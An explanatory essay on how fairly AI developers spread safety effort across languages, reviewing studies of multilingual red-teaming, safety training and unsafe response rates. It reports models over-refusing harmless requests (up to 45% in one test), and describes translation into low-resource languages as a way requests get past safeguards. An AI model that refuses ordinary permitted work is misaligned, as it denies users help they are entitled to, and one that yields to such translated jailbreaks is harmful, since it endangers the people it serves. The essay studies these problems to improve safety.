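# Distributive justice in where AI developers spend their safety effort

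## What does a developer distribute when it spends on safety?

Large language models power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The companies that develop them spend some of their money and staff time on stopping the models from doing harm, such as explaining how to make a poison or encouraging someone who is thinking of suicide. Most of that work happens in English and a few other major languages, while the people who use the models speak hundreds. Developers can't test and train in every language at once, so time a specialist spends on Spanish is unavailable for Amharic. Whoever sets the budget therefore decides, knowingly or not, who will have the safer product. Such decisions fall under distributive justice, the branch of moral and political philosophy concerned with who should get what share of a scarce good or an unavoidable burden, and why.

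### How developers make a model safe

A language model first learns to predict text, using a collection that includes much of the public internet. This stage, called pre-training, teaches it language and a good deal of dangerous knowledge. Most safety effort comes afterwards. Safety effort is the staff time, money, data and computing that a developer spends on red-teaming, safety fine-tuning, filters and safety evaluation.

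Red-teaming means trying to make a model behave harmfully in order to find and fix its failures. Red-teamers collect jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safety measures. Safety fine-tuning trains the model further so that it declines harmful requests and answers sensitive ones safely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the main method, in which human annotators rate the model's answers and training steers the model towards the kind they rated highly. Developers also train the model on the jailbreaks that red-teamers have found, which they can do only for failures that somebody has looked for.

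Filters are separate programs that screen users' messages and the model's answers. Developers add them because fine-tuning alone is not reliable.

Safety evaluation is systematic testing of a model before or after release. Evaluators usually give the model a long list of harmful requests and measure its unsafe response rate (often called the attack success rate), which is the share it answers instead of declining or redirecting safely. A model can get an excellent score by declining nearly everything, so careful evaluators also measure over-refusal, which is declining or hedging on a harmless request because it looks dangerous. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The model gave unsafe answers to fewer than 1% of plain harmful requests, but it also turned down between 32% and 45% of harmless ones. The second figure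 is probably too high, since the human experts who checked a sample of the prompts agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels. Even so, much of the model's safety came from caution that also denied ordinary users help with harmless requests.

All of this work needs people and data in the language concerned. A red-teamer who doesn't speak Hausa can run an English attack through a translation program, which will catch some failures but miss those that depend on local knowledge. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, cites a model that recommended toxic local products to Hausa speakers as safe for people. Test questions written in English are unlikely to mention those products.

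Neuwinger and colleagues tried to measure what translated test prompts miss. They filled the same request with either generic harmful terms or local ones, such as the name of a regional extremist group, and kept the rest of the wording fixed. The two versions drew unsafe answers about equally often, but fewer than half of the harmful behaviours that either version brought out appeared under both. A developer that tests only with translated prompts would miss the many that appeared only with local terms.

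Fine-tuning needs thousands of example requests and answers in the language, and people who can judge them. Thirty annotators, ten language coordinators, three meta-annotators and two administrative assistants worked on *AfriGuard* (2026), a safety project for African languages. Three native speakers labelled the material in each language, under a coordinator who oversaw recruitment, reviewed trial tasks and validated the finished work. When annotators disagreed too often, they had to review their labels. *TukaBench* (2026), a collection of jailbreaks in seven African languages, used only two native speakers per language, hired through the freelancing site Upwork and paid 50 cents a prompt.

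At 50 cents a prompt, wages are probably the smaller part of the problem. Recruiting native speakers for such sensitive work is slow and costly, according to Neuwinger and colleagues. Using another language model instead is also difficult, because the examples have to be harmful and a well-trained model will often refuse to write or translate them. Neuwinger and colleagues therefore replace the harmful phrase in an English request with a labelled blank, have a model translate the harmless remainder, and fill in the blank directly in the new language. They produced test prompts in 60 languages this way, and human experts checked the results in 11 of them.

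Filters and evaluations also need language-specific work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, warns in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that a filter trained mostly on text in one language at a time can miss a message that mixes two languages or spells one in an unfamiliar script. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Evaluators have to test the model and the filter separately to find out which has failed. Developers often use another language model to grade the answers, but in a joint exercise led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, the automated grades differed from those of human experts in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. The automated grader therefore needs checking against native speakers in each language. For biological weapons, the Forum wants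 graders who are both fluent in the language and expert in biology, and such people are scarce.

Researchers call a language low-resource if it has little digital text and few trained annotators, and high-resource if it has plenty of both. The number of speakers doesn't determine the category. Hausa, for example, is low-resource even though it has tens of millions of speakers.

### Effort, protection and residual risk

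"Fair shares of safety" could mean that each language gets a fair share of the effort, measured in hours, dollars or training examples. It could also refer to protection, which is how much that effort lowers people's risk, or to residual risk, which is the chance and severity of harm that remain after a developer's safety measures.

The same proportional protection can leave people with different levels of residual risk. Suppose a developer's measures remove nine tenths of the risk in two languages, and the speakers of one began with five times the risk of the other. They still end with five times the residual risk. The remaining risk also depends on more than how often the model responds unsafely. It depends on how many people ask, what they do with the answer, and who is there to stop them. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a country with weak controls on biological materials.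 An answer that would be fairly harmless elsewhere may be of real help to an attacker there.

There is also experimental evidence that equal effort can produce unequal protection. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) used the same amount of safety training in each of twelve European languages. They started from two versions of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, that other people had already modified to remove the tendency to refuse. They trained each version on 2,889 examples per language, and each example paired a harmful request with a refusal to imitate and a harmful answer to avoid.

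Before training, the smaller model's unsafe response rate ranged from 26% in German to 79% in Polish, but the two groups of languages had almost the same average. It was 59.8% in the six high-resource languages (English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese) and 59.0% in the six that the researchers class as low-resource (Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian). After training, the averages were 1.06% and 5.98%. The same effort had cut the rate by 59 percentage points in the first group and 53 in the second, but a harmful request in the second group was now nearly six times as likely to get a harmful answer. In the larger model, the final rates were 0.17% and 0.77%, so the second group's rate was still more than four times the first's, although the gap was only 0.6 percentage points.

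Languages with much less text than Polish or Czech may well fare worse, as an older experiment suggests. In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) translated one set of safety data into several languages and trained Llama 2 on all of it together. Leaving aside irrelevant answers, the rate of harmful ones fell from 77.4% to 57.4% in high-resource languages, but only from 80.4% to 70.6% in a low-resource group that included Hausa, Igbo and Urdu. Llama 2 is weak by present standards, so these rates are a poor guide to current products, but the explanation Shen and colleagues offer is still useful. They trace the problem to pre-training, where the model had seen too little of these languages for later safety training to work well. If they are right, some of the inequality exists before a developer spends anything on safety.

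Safety training in one language can improve a model's behaviour in others, and the degree to which it does is called cross-lingual transfer. Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the smaller model on one language at a time and found that transfer was very uneven. After training on Latvian alone, the model still gave unsafe answers to 35% of harmful requests in English and 8.07% in Latvian. After training on English alone, it gave unsafe answers to 6.16% of harmful requests in Latvian, so on this measure English data helped Latvian speakers more than Latvian data did.

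English training alone may not be enough. After English-only training, the smaller model often stopped answering in the user's own language, which protects that user poorly. In the larger model the result was reversed, and English-only training left an average unsafe response rate of 9.06% in the six low-resource languages, against 0.77% when all twelve languages received a share of the training. Neuwinger and colleagues, who trained several models on data in many languages, found that gains in languages outside the training set were close to those inside it. Transfer between languages is therefore real, but a developer cannot assume its size or even its direction. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* that 22 of 61 model configurations were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages, so speakers of low-resource languages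 are not always worse off.

A budget broken down by language would therefore be weak evidence of who is safe. Even if a developer spent the same amount in every language, the amounts it spent for the benefit of each language's speakers could be very unequal.

### What distributive justice asks

*Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (Kuppler, Kern and colleagues, 2021) describes theories of distributive justice as having two main components, a principle and a metric. The principle is the rule for setting shares, and the metric is the kind of good or burden to which the rule applies. A theory also needs a set of recipients. In AI safety, these might be individual users or whole language communities. The choice matters because treating communities equally can mean treating people very unequally when one community is a hundred times the size of another.

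The metric could be effort, protection or residual risk. Kuppler and colleagues assume for simplicity that a given amount of a resource is equally valuable to everyone who receives it, though they acknowledge that people differ in how much well-being they can get from it. That assumption fails for safety effort because the same training gives much more protection in some languages than in others.

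Philosophers have mostly worked out these theories for whole societies. A developer dividing a budget looks more like a hospital with too few ventilators, and the literature on local justice studies institutions of that sort. Das (2022), in *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, draws on the political theorist Jon Elster to set out three rules that such institutions follow in practice. Some give to whoever is in greatest need, as when the sickest patients get transplants first. Some give to whoever will be best off afterwards, as a selective school may do. Others give where the resource will make the most difference, as medics do on a battlefield. The comparison with a developer is imperfect, because Das writes about resources that society controls or regulates, and a safety budget belongs to a company. Safety training in one language may also help speakers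 of another, whereas a donated kidney helps only the patient who receives it.

Three moral views give different instructions for dividing the budget.

According to utilitarianism, the best allocation produces the most total well-being, with everyone's well-being counted equally. A utilitarian developer would ask how much harm the next block of effort could prevent in each language, and would not give a harm extra weight because of who suffers it.

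Prioritarianism holds that a benefit matters more morally the worse off the recipient is. Prioritarians can disagree about how much more. If they give extreme weight to the worse off, the view approaches maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst-off position is best.

Rights-based views hold that individuals have claims that greater total benefits to others do not automatically override. One such claim might be to a safety floor, a minimum level of protection that a developer owes every user before it gives any group more.

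### Three languages and one tranche

The differences between these views are easier to see when they are applied to the same example. Suppose a developer offers one model in three languages, L, S and T. L is a high-resource language with a large, prosperous market. S and T are low-resource languages, S with many users and T with very few. All figures are invented.

| Language | Users | Serious harms per million users a year | Serious harms a year | Revenue per user a year |
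|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 90 million | 10 | 900 | $20 |
| S | 10 million | 80 | 800 | $1 |
| T | 100,000 | 80 | 8 | $1 |

A serious harm is one that is about as bad as a grave injury and would not have happened without an unsafe answer from the model. All such harms count as equally bad, each user uses only one of the languages, and all users of a given language face the same risk. The numbers are for residual risk, meaning the harms that occur despite the developer's existing safety measures.

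The developer can fund one more tranche, an indivisible block of safety effort that costs the same in any language and halves the risk in the language that receives it. In L, it would cut the risk from 10 to 5 per million and prevent 450 harms a year. In S, it would cut the risk from 80 to 40 per million and prevent 400 harms a year. In T, it would reduce each user's risk by as much as in S but prevent only 4 harms a year. L earns the company $1.8 billion a year, S $10 million, and T $100,000.

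Two of these assumptions depart from the evidence. The first is that a tranche halves the risk in any language, although the results of Krasnodębska and colleagues suggest that the same effort would achieve proportionally less in S and T. The second is that a tranche spent on one language does nothing for the other two, although safety training often spreads between languages. Because both are stipulated, people who disagree about where the tranche should go cannot be disagreeing about how well safety training works.

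## Where does safety effort go, and why?

Developers do not publish their safety budgets by language. Outsiders don't know how many hours of red-teaming a company pays for in Hindi or what it spends on training examples in Swahili, so they have to use proxies. The most useful are the languages that researchers study and the languages in which developers say they have tested their models. Neither measures spending directly, because companies do some safety work that they never write up and university papers are not part of a company's budget. Still, developers borrow test questions, training examples and methods from published research, so they have to pay for more of the work themselves in languages that researchers have studied little.

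### What researchers study

The fullest count is in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, by Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025). Three of the five authors work at Cohere Labs, the research arm of a company that sells multilingual models, and the other two are at Brown University. They collected papers with "safe" or "safety" in the abstract from the conferences and workshops held between 2020 and 2024 by the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scholarly society for research on language technology. They reviewed the nearly 300 results by hand, discarded the 28% that were not about language model safety, and recorded the topic of each remaining paper and the languages it covered.

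English came up nearly ten times as often as Chinese, the second most common language. In 2020 there were 5 more papers on English alone than on everything else, and by 2024 the difference was 83. Work on other languages also grew, so part of the widening gap comes from the growth of the field, but other languages were not catching up.

Counting papers also makes the smaller languages look better served than they are. Afrikaans appears in only one paper, which covers about 30 languages. Swahili and Telugu also appear mostly in large multilingual comparisons, which seldom have room to cover dangers specific to one place. Such a study might miss the example Yong and colleagues give from South-East Asia, where "banana" is an insult for people of Asian descent accused of adopting Western values.

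The gap was widest for jailbreaks and alignment (here, training a model to behave as its developers intend), the topics closest to a developer's own safety work. Half of the English-only papers (50.6%) never named the language they studied, while every paper on another language did. Readers of the unlabelled papers could easily mistake a finding about English for one about language models in general.

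The survey's method could bias the result in either direction. Yong and colleagues chose ACL venues because they expected more linguistic variety there than at the big machine-learning conferences, where the imbalance may well be worse. But a search for the word "safety" will miss some work on hate speech and offensive language, which people study in many languages without calling it safety. The count also stops in 2024. Neuwinger and colleagues, Krasnodębska and colleagues, *AfriGuard* and *TukaBench* all date from 2026, so the imbalance has probably shrunk, though nobody seems to have repeated the count.

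Public safety test sets have also been mostly in English. Yong and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Zhichen Dong and others in which every test set included English. Only two were bilingual, and both paired English with Chinese.

### What developers report testing

Developers usually release a system card with a new model, describing how they trained and tested it. Yong and colleagues examined the system cards for the top-ranked models on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on the answers of competing models. Of the 24 models with a system card, 20 worked in a wide range of languages. Developers reported multilingual safety training and red-teaming for only 5.

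Some of the other developers may have done the work without reporting it. Even developers that report it may cover few languages. Meta published red-teaming results for Llama 3 in eight languages, six of them high-resource. Other people then adapted the model for languages outside that list, such as Indonesian. According to Yong and colleagues, developers mostly red-team in the languages they have used for fine-tuning. This is convenient because they already have the staff and data, but it means the languages with the least safety training also get the least testing. Yong and colleagues suggest that developers should at least warn users when they have done no safety training in their users' language.

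That survey is now a year and a half old. Anthropic's more recent *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, reports tests of single harmful requests across 16 policy areas in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The unsafe response rate was 5.33% through the programming interface that other companies use to build products, without any added instructions. It was 0.47% in Anthropic's own app, which gives the model a set of safety instructions before each conversation. Over-refusal was 0% through the interface and 0.34% in the app.

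The higher unsafe rate probably overstates the danger. Anthropic graded strictly, counting as unsafe even answers that discouraged drug use but gave practical details about injecting. It also ran the tests without the extra monitoring it applies to the released product. Even so, the difference between the two settings matters for people who reach the model through a local company's app, because their protection depends partly on whether that company writes good safety instructions.

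The figures pool all seven languages, so they don't show whether Hindi speakers fare worse than English speakers. Suppose Anthropic used the same number of requests in each language. The programming interface's overall unsafe response rate of 5.33% could then mean a rate of 3% in six languages and 19.3% in the seventh. For the app, even if every unsafe answer had come in one language, the rate there would be only 3.3%. This is good evidence that the app handles single harmful requests well in all seven languages. One more column of results would show whether the programming interface does too, and Yong and colleagues recommend that developers report the worst language's score alongside the average.

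Longer conversations are harder for the model. When a simulated user talked about suicide or self-harm over several turns, Anthropic judged the whole conversation appropriate in 60% of cases without the app's instructions and in 94% with them. The samples were small, with margins of error of 14 and 7 percentage points. Anthropic names no languages in its general account of how it runs multi-turn tests, so the published evidence on languages is thinnest for the longer conversations the model finds harder.

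Market value alone probably doesn't explain the choice of the seven languages. It could explain why Korean, with about 80 million speakers, is included and Bengali, with well over 200 million, is not. But Spanish and Portuguese are also missing, and both are substantial markets. The seven languages use six different scripts, so Anthropic may have wanted to see whether safety training carries over to languages that look very different from English. That would be a sensible way to choose a small sample, but none of the seven is usually classed as a low-resource language.

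Anthropic tests the model's ability in far more languages than it tests the model's safety. The card's multilingual section uses GMMLU, a general-knowledge test in 42 languages, and MILU, which covers ten Indian languages and English. Both are multiple-choice tests, which are cheap to run and easy to mark, whereas a grader has to read and judge a reply about self-harm. This difference in cost may explain much of the difference in coverage. Anthropic has since upgraded the model, announcing the new version in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on 9 November.

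The reports of other large developers are less specific. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on jailbreaks, mental health, hallucinations, deception and other topics, but none in the first nine chapters is devoted to languages. Any of those tests may still include prompts in languages other than English. Google's November 2025 card for Gemini 3 Pro has a line for multilingual safety, but it gives only the change since the previous model and does not name the languages. From reports like these, a speaker of Amharic or Quechua cannot find out whether anyone has tested the product in their language.

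### How Facebook divided its effort

Social media offers a better view of how a technology company divides such a budget. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, copied thousands of internal documents and passed them to regulators and the press. In September of that year, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Facebook's staff and contractors had spent more than 3.2 million hours in 2020 finding, labelling or removing false and misleading posts. Only 13% of those hours were spent on content from outside the United States.

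Sheera Frenkel and Davey Alba described the same division a month later in the *New York Times* article *In India, Facebook Grapples With an Amplified Version of Its Problems*. Of the time Facebook budgeted for classifying misinformation, 87% went to the United States and 13% to the rest of the world, although North Americans made up only about 10% of daily users. Per daily user, that is roughly 60 times as much effort in North America as elsewhere. Facebook objected that the figures were incomplete because they left out its fact-checking partners, most of whom worked abroad. If so, the true ratio was lower, but the company did not publish one.

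A company can treat a country as a priority and still neglect most of its languages, as Facebook did in India. According to internal documents that Casey Newton described in *The Verge* in October 2021, Facebook ranked countries by how closely it would watch their elections, and put India in the top group with Brazil and the United States. But Frenkel and Alba reported that it had trained its automated systems in only five of India's 22 official languages.

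The comparison with AI developers has limits. Misinformation was only one part of Facebook's safety work, and 2020 was an American election year. Content moderation also transfers poorly between languages, because moderating Tamil posts takes people who read Tamil or a classifier built for it. English safety training, by contrast, often gives speakers of other languages some protection. If an AI developer divided its effort as Facebook did, protection would probably be less uneven than spending. The Facebook case is mainly useful for testing explanations of why safety effort goes where it does, because the company's revenue and user numbers were public.

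### Why English comes first

The most obvious explanation is money. In the last quarter of 2020, Facebook earned $53.56 per user in the United States and Canada, $4.05 in Asia and the Pacific, and $2.77 in the countries it called "Rest of World". Chatbot prices also vary with what people can pay. In August 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Go, a cheaper subscription, in India for 399 rupees (about $4.50) a month. Its standard subscription cost $20 a month in the United States.

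Safety effort protects revenue that a scandal, a lawsuit or a ban might put at risk, but it rarely brings in revenue directly. A purely commercial developer would therefore ask how much it stands to lose in each market. In the running example, suppose the tranche costs $1 million. In L, where the company earns $1.8 billion a year, the tranche would pay for itself by saving less than a tenth of one per cent of a year's revenue. In S it would have to save a tenth of a year's revenue. In T it would cost ten times what the company earns there in a year, so it could not pay for itself within the year even if it prevented the loss of every user. The number of people harmed affects this calculation only if the harm costs the company money.

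Haugen told a US Senate subcommittee that Facebook seemed to invest more in the users who made it more money, even though more profitable users might not be in more danger. The *Wall Street Journal*'s report further supports this. Outside the United States, Facebook had spent almost three times as many hours on "brand safety", which includes keeping advertisements away from objectionable posts, as on false and misleading content. It could evidently do this kind of work abroad when advertisers wanted it.

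But revenue can't be the whole explanation. The United States and Canada brought in about half of Facebook's revenue in 2020, but the United States alone got 87% of the hours Facebook spent on misinformation. If Facebook had allocated those hours in proportion to revenue, the rest of the world would have had nearly four times the share it got.

Pressure at home probably accounts for much of the rest. Facebook's executives had to answer to Congress and to American reporters about an American election, and no other country's legislature had as much power over the company. The large Western AI developers are in a similar position. Anthropic names California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI in its account of the rules it must follow. EU law also affects what developers disclose about languages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public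 Summary of Training Content* describes the training data as multilingual, with strong coverage of English and substantial representation of the EU's official languages, and mentions other languages only as a group. A summary written for a European regulator would put European languages first, so this is weak evidence about the data, but it does show that OpenAI had to answer European regulators' questions.

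Lawsuits have a similar effect. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI introduced parental controls the next month, though it may already have been preparing them. Families in other countries could use the controls too, so attention to an American case can help people elsewhere. But developers choose which problems to fix from the ones they hear about, and they hear about a failure when a victim's family has a lawyer or when a journalist writes about it in a language their staff can read. If a similar conversation takes place in Hausa, the company may never learn of it.

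Even a developer that wanted to spend more on a low-resource language might struggle. Recruiting annotators is slow, and for English many researchers now avoid it by having a model write the training examples. One such method is constitutional AI, in which people write principles and the model criticises and revises its own answers to fit them. Yong and colleagues think developers could do the same for other languages and cultures. They would need native speakers and cultural experts to write the principles and check the results. They would also need a model that already writes the language well, so the method is least available for languages with the least human data.

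The shortage can also perpetuate itself. If a model works badly in a language, few people use it in that language, so the developer sees few conversations that could reveal problems and has little evidence that more safety work is needed. A low count of reported incidents in Igbo may mean that the model is safe in Igbo or that hardly anyone was in a position to notice problems.

Academic habits also push safety research toward English. Yong and colleagues borrow the term "square-one bias" for researchers' tendency to go beyond the standard problem in only one direction at a time, so that those who study safety usually do it in English and those who study many languages usually measure accuracy. They also found that papers on a single language other than English were 46% more likely than English-only papers to appear at workshops, which are less prestigious than the main conferences. They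 take this as a sign that such work has more trouble getting into the conferences, but workshops may also attract narrower studies on any subject. If Yong and colleagues are right, a young researcher who wants a job has a reason to choose English.

### Waiting for someone else to pay

Much of what low-resource languages lack would be useful to every developer. A good set of Hausa test questions, for example, could be used to test any company's model. This creates a free-rider problem, in which each developer waits for another to pay.

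Suppose a shared collection of tests and training examples in S would cost $3 million, and four developers would each gain $1 million from having it. Together they would gain $4 million, so it is worth building. But a developer that paid for it alone would lose $2 million, while its three rivals would each gain $1 million without paying. If each developer decides separately and considers only its own gains and costs, nobody builds it. These figures exclude users' interest in not being harmed, so the collection might be worth building even if the developers' combined gain were less than the cost.

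A company can avoid subsidising its rivals by keeping the data to itself. But then it pays the full $3 million itself, and any other developer that wants the same protection has to hire scarce annotators to repeat the work. Secrecy is sometimes justified, since a public list of working jailbreaks would also help attackers. That reason is weaker for material that contains no working attack, such as a list of toxic local products or regional slang for drugs.

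The economist Mancur Olson pointed out in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a group can escape this trap if one member gains enough to pay for everything. If one of the four developers had most of the users in S and stood to gain $3.5 million, it would build the collection even though the others would benefit too. This is more likely in a language with one dominant product, and much less likely in T, where the whole market is worth $100,000 a year.

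Developers and others also share more than the simple theory predicts. Cohere published a collection of harmful prompts that people had written in eight languages, including Filipino and Serbian, and other developers can use it. Cohere sells to businesses in many countries, so a reputation for multilingual work may be worth more to it than the advantage it gives up by sharing the prompts. Researchers have built collections for African languages, and government institutes have shared the work of multilingual testing, as in the exercise led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute. These efforts help, but a free-rider problem can persist even when some people contribute, because there can still be less of the shared resource than everyone together would be willing to pay for. The small number of annotators behind *TukaBench* is at least consistent with such a shortfall.

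### Incentives that pull the other way

Developers also have selfish reasons to look beyond English, the clearest of which is growth. Most people who can afford a subscription in rich countries have already heard of ChatGPT, so much of the future growth in users has to come from elsewhere. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in February 2026 that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in India. OpenAI began offering Indian users a free year of ChatGPT Go in November 2025. A company that gives its product to users for free expects to earn money from them later, and a scandal in India could reduce those earnings. Current revenue therefore understates how much a developer has at stake in a fast-growing market.

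The effect on languages is less certain, because many Indians use chatbots in English. Growth in India gives developers a reason to work on Hindi, which is one of Anthropic's seven test languages, and perhaps on Tamil and Telugu. It gives them little reason to work on smaller Indian languages, and none to work on Hausa. Governments can add to the pressure. At the AI summit India hosted in February 2026, several leading developers made voluntary commitments that included better multilingual evaluation.

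Business customers abroad have more leverage than individual users. An Indonesian bank that puts a chatbot on its website answers to its regulator and customers, so it has good reason to demand tests in Indonesian before it signs a contract. But the bank wants to prevent bad financial advice, leaked account details and embarrassing replies. It may not care much how the underlying model responds to a teenager who asks about self-harm in another app. Similarly, the protection that Facebook's advertisers paid for abroad mainly covered their brands.

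The threat of attack is another reason to spend safety effort on a language. A person who wants help with a weapon can run a request through a translation program and translate the answer back. Yong and colleagues note that requests in languages with little pre-training data can get past a model's safety measures. If so, a weakness in Zulu endangers people in London and San Francisco, and even a developer that earns nothing from Zulu speakers has reason to fix it. The Frontier Model Forum's guidance on multilingual testing, which proposes different levels of coverage for different languages, deals with this kind of risk.

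That incentive is strong but covers only some harms. It gives a developer a reason to check whether a request in Zulu will produce instructions for making a nerve agent, but much less reason to check how the model answers a Zulu speaker thinking of suicide, because a bad answer harms the person who asked and almost nobody at the company will hear of it.

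## How much less protected are people who use other languages?

In 2023 Yong, Menghini and Bach found that GPT-4's safeguards failed on 79% of a set of harmful requests in low-resource languages but on fewer than 1% in English, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026). Later results are much less uniform. Deng and colleagues (2024), cited in the same paper, found that requests in low-resource languages were about three times as likely to draw harmful content as requests in high-resource ones. Their test set, MultiJail, has 315 harmful requests, each in ten languages. When Zhang and colleagues put those requests to newer models, some did worst in Swahili or Javanese and others in English.

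### Ten languages and 1.9 million answers

Zhang and colleagues tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, most of them at four randomness settings, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every request ten times in English, Chinese, Arabic, Bengali, Thai, Korean, Vietnamese, Italian, Swahili and Javanese. GPT-5.2 graded the answers from 1 (full compliance) to 5 (clear refusal), and the researchers counted scores of 4 and 5 as safe. Most of the models were smaller, cheaper ones from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the rates are a poor guide to the strongest current products.

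An unsafe response rate doesn't reveal why a model failed. A high rate in Swahili could mean that the model is careless in every language, that it copes badly with Swahili, or that a few of the Swahili requests are peculiar. To separate these explanations, Zhang and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each candidate and the difficulty of each question from the same set of marks. Here the candidates are model configurations, and a safe answer is a pass. The probability of a safe answer is

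σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. θ is the configuration's general safety, and δ adjusts it for the language. β is how hard the request is to handle safely in English, γ is the difficulty that the language adds to every request, and τ is any further difficulty specific to this request in this language. α measures how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones. For English, δ, γ and τ are zero.

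Suppose, as an invented example, that θ is 2, β is 0 and α is 1. The probability of a safe answer in English is then σ(2), or 88%. If Swahili adds 0.5 to the difficulty of every request and a further 1 to this one, the probability falls to σ(0.5), or 62%. A plain count would show only that the unsafe response rate had risen from 12% to 38%. The statistical model also shows that two thirds of the added difficulty is specific to this request, which may just need a better translation.

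The method needs some fixed points because, if every Bengali request looks hard, the data alone aren't enough to tell whether the difficulty belongs to the language or to each request separately. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose the 40 requests that had the most similar results across languages and held their τ close to zero. In their tests on simulated data, this procedure did worse than random selection when half the requests had gaps that all ran in the same direction, but better when the simulated gaps resembled the real ones.

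Unsafe response rates differed widely between developers. Averaged over the ten languages, they ranged from 2.3% to 4.4% for Claude configurations, 2.9% to 3.0% for DeepSeek, 4.2% to 6.6% for GPT, 3.5% to 11.8% for Gemini and 5.3% to 28.1% for Grok.

English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations. This reversal was clearest in Grok, which gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of requests in English, 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali. In the Grok versions that answer without reasoning first, the rates were 35.4% in English and 18.8% in Bengali.

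The figure of 22 overstates how many models showed the reversal, because sixteen of those configurations are four Grok models at four settings each and another four are a single DeepSeek model. But when Zhang and colleagues counted each model once, the share was about the same, at 6 of 16.

They also repeated the test with XSafety, another set of requests, which covers only four of the same ten languages. English was again the least safe language in 22 configurations, this time out of 53, but eight GPT configurations had replaced eight Grok ones. The reversal is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of MultiJail, but whether a given model is safer in English seems to depend partly on which requests and languages the tester chooses.

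A good average safety score in a low-resource language can also hide weak spots. After allowing for each language's general difficulty, Zhang and colleagues found that 44% of the requests they had not used as fixed points were harder to handle safely in Javanese than in English. The share was 34% in Swahili and between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages. The largest gaps were mostly in physical matters such as theft and weapons, and the gaps were smaller in abstract subjects such as discrimination. Answers in low-resource languages also varied more from one attempt to the next, so a test that asks each question only once is less reliable in those languages.

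### Smaller gaps in a joint government test

A joint exercise led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute found a modest advantage for English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institute and its partners in Japan, Kenya, Canada and elsewhere produced more than 6,000 translated prompts. The exercise covered ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu, Farsi and Malay, and five subjects: privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks. The partners tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and people who knew each language judged whether the answers were acceptable, meaning both safe and relevant.

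On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable, and every language came within about 10 to 15% of the English result. Unacceptable answers were not always dangerous, because an answer could fail for being irrelevant and some of the prompts were harmless.

The gap between English and the other languages varied in size, and sometimes in direction, by subject. Jailbreaks were the weakest area. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, only about half the answers were acceptable for at least one of the models. Japanese and Korean have plenty of text and annotators, so these resources did not guarantee protection. On privacy, the models did worse in English than in the other languages. When only one of the English and Cantonese answers was acceptable, it was as likely to be the Cantonese one as the English one.

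The choice of model mattered a great deal for Swahili speakers, since the two models' results in Swahili differed by up to 31 percentage points in a single subject. These figures are only rough indications, because the institutes used one run per language for the final results and most languages had few annotators.

### African languages

Studies of African languages have produced some of the most alarming figures, though several are based on weak evidence. Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, a Nigerian language with about two million speakers. If every answer other than a refusal was unsafe, a harmful request in Hausa was about six times as likely to get an unsafe answer as one in English.

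But Faruna used only 14 requests per language, so each one accounts for about seven percentage points, and the difference between Yoruba and Igala is about three requests. The English requests were also worded differently, which mixes the effect of language with the effect of wording. And the program that sorted the answers looked for English refusal phrases, so it could count a polite refusal in Yoruba as compliance. Gemini may well have been less safe in all four languages, but the figures probably exaggerate the difference. Zhang and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, though not in these four languages, and no Gemini configuration had an average unsafe response rate above 11.8%.

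*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) compared English with Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Most models were less safe in the Nigerian languages. GPT-4o mini had the largest gap, with an unsafe response rate 23 percentage points higher in Yoruba than in English. Gemini 2.0 Flash was the most consistent. Most of the models understood Yoruba poorly, which lowered their unsafe response rates without making them more cautious.

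Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, examined the internal workings of small open models instead of grading their answers. A language model represents each request internally as a long list of numbers. The team averaged these lists for harmful English requests and subtracted the average for harmless ones. The difference is a direction that earlier researchers had linked to refusing. The team then did the same subtraction in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili and measured how much of the English direction reappeared. A score of 100% would mean that all of it reappeared, and a negative score would mean that the difference pointed the opposite way.

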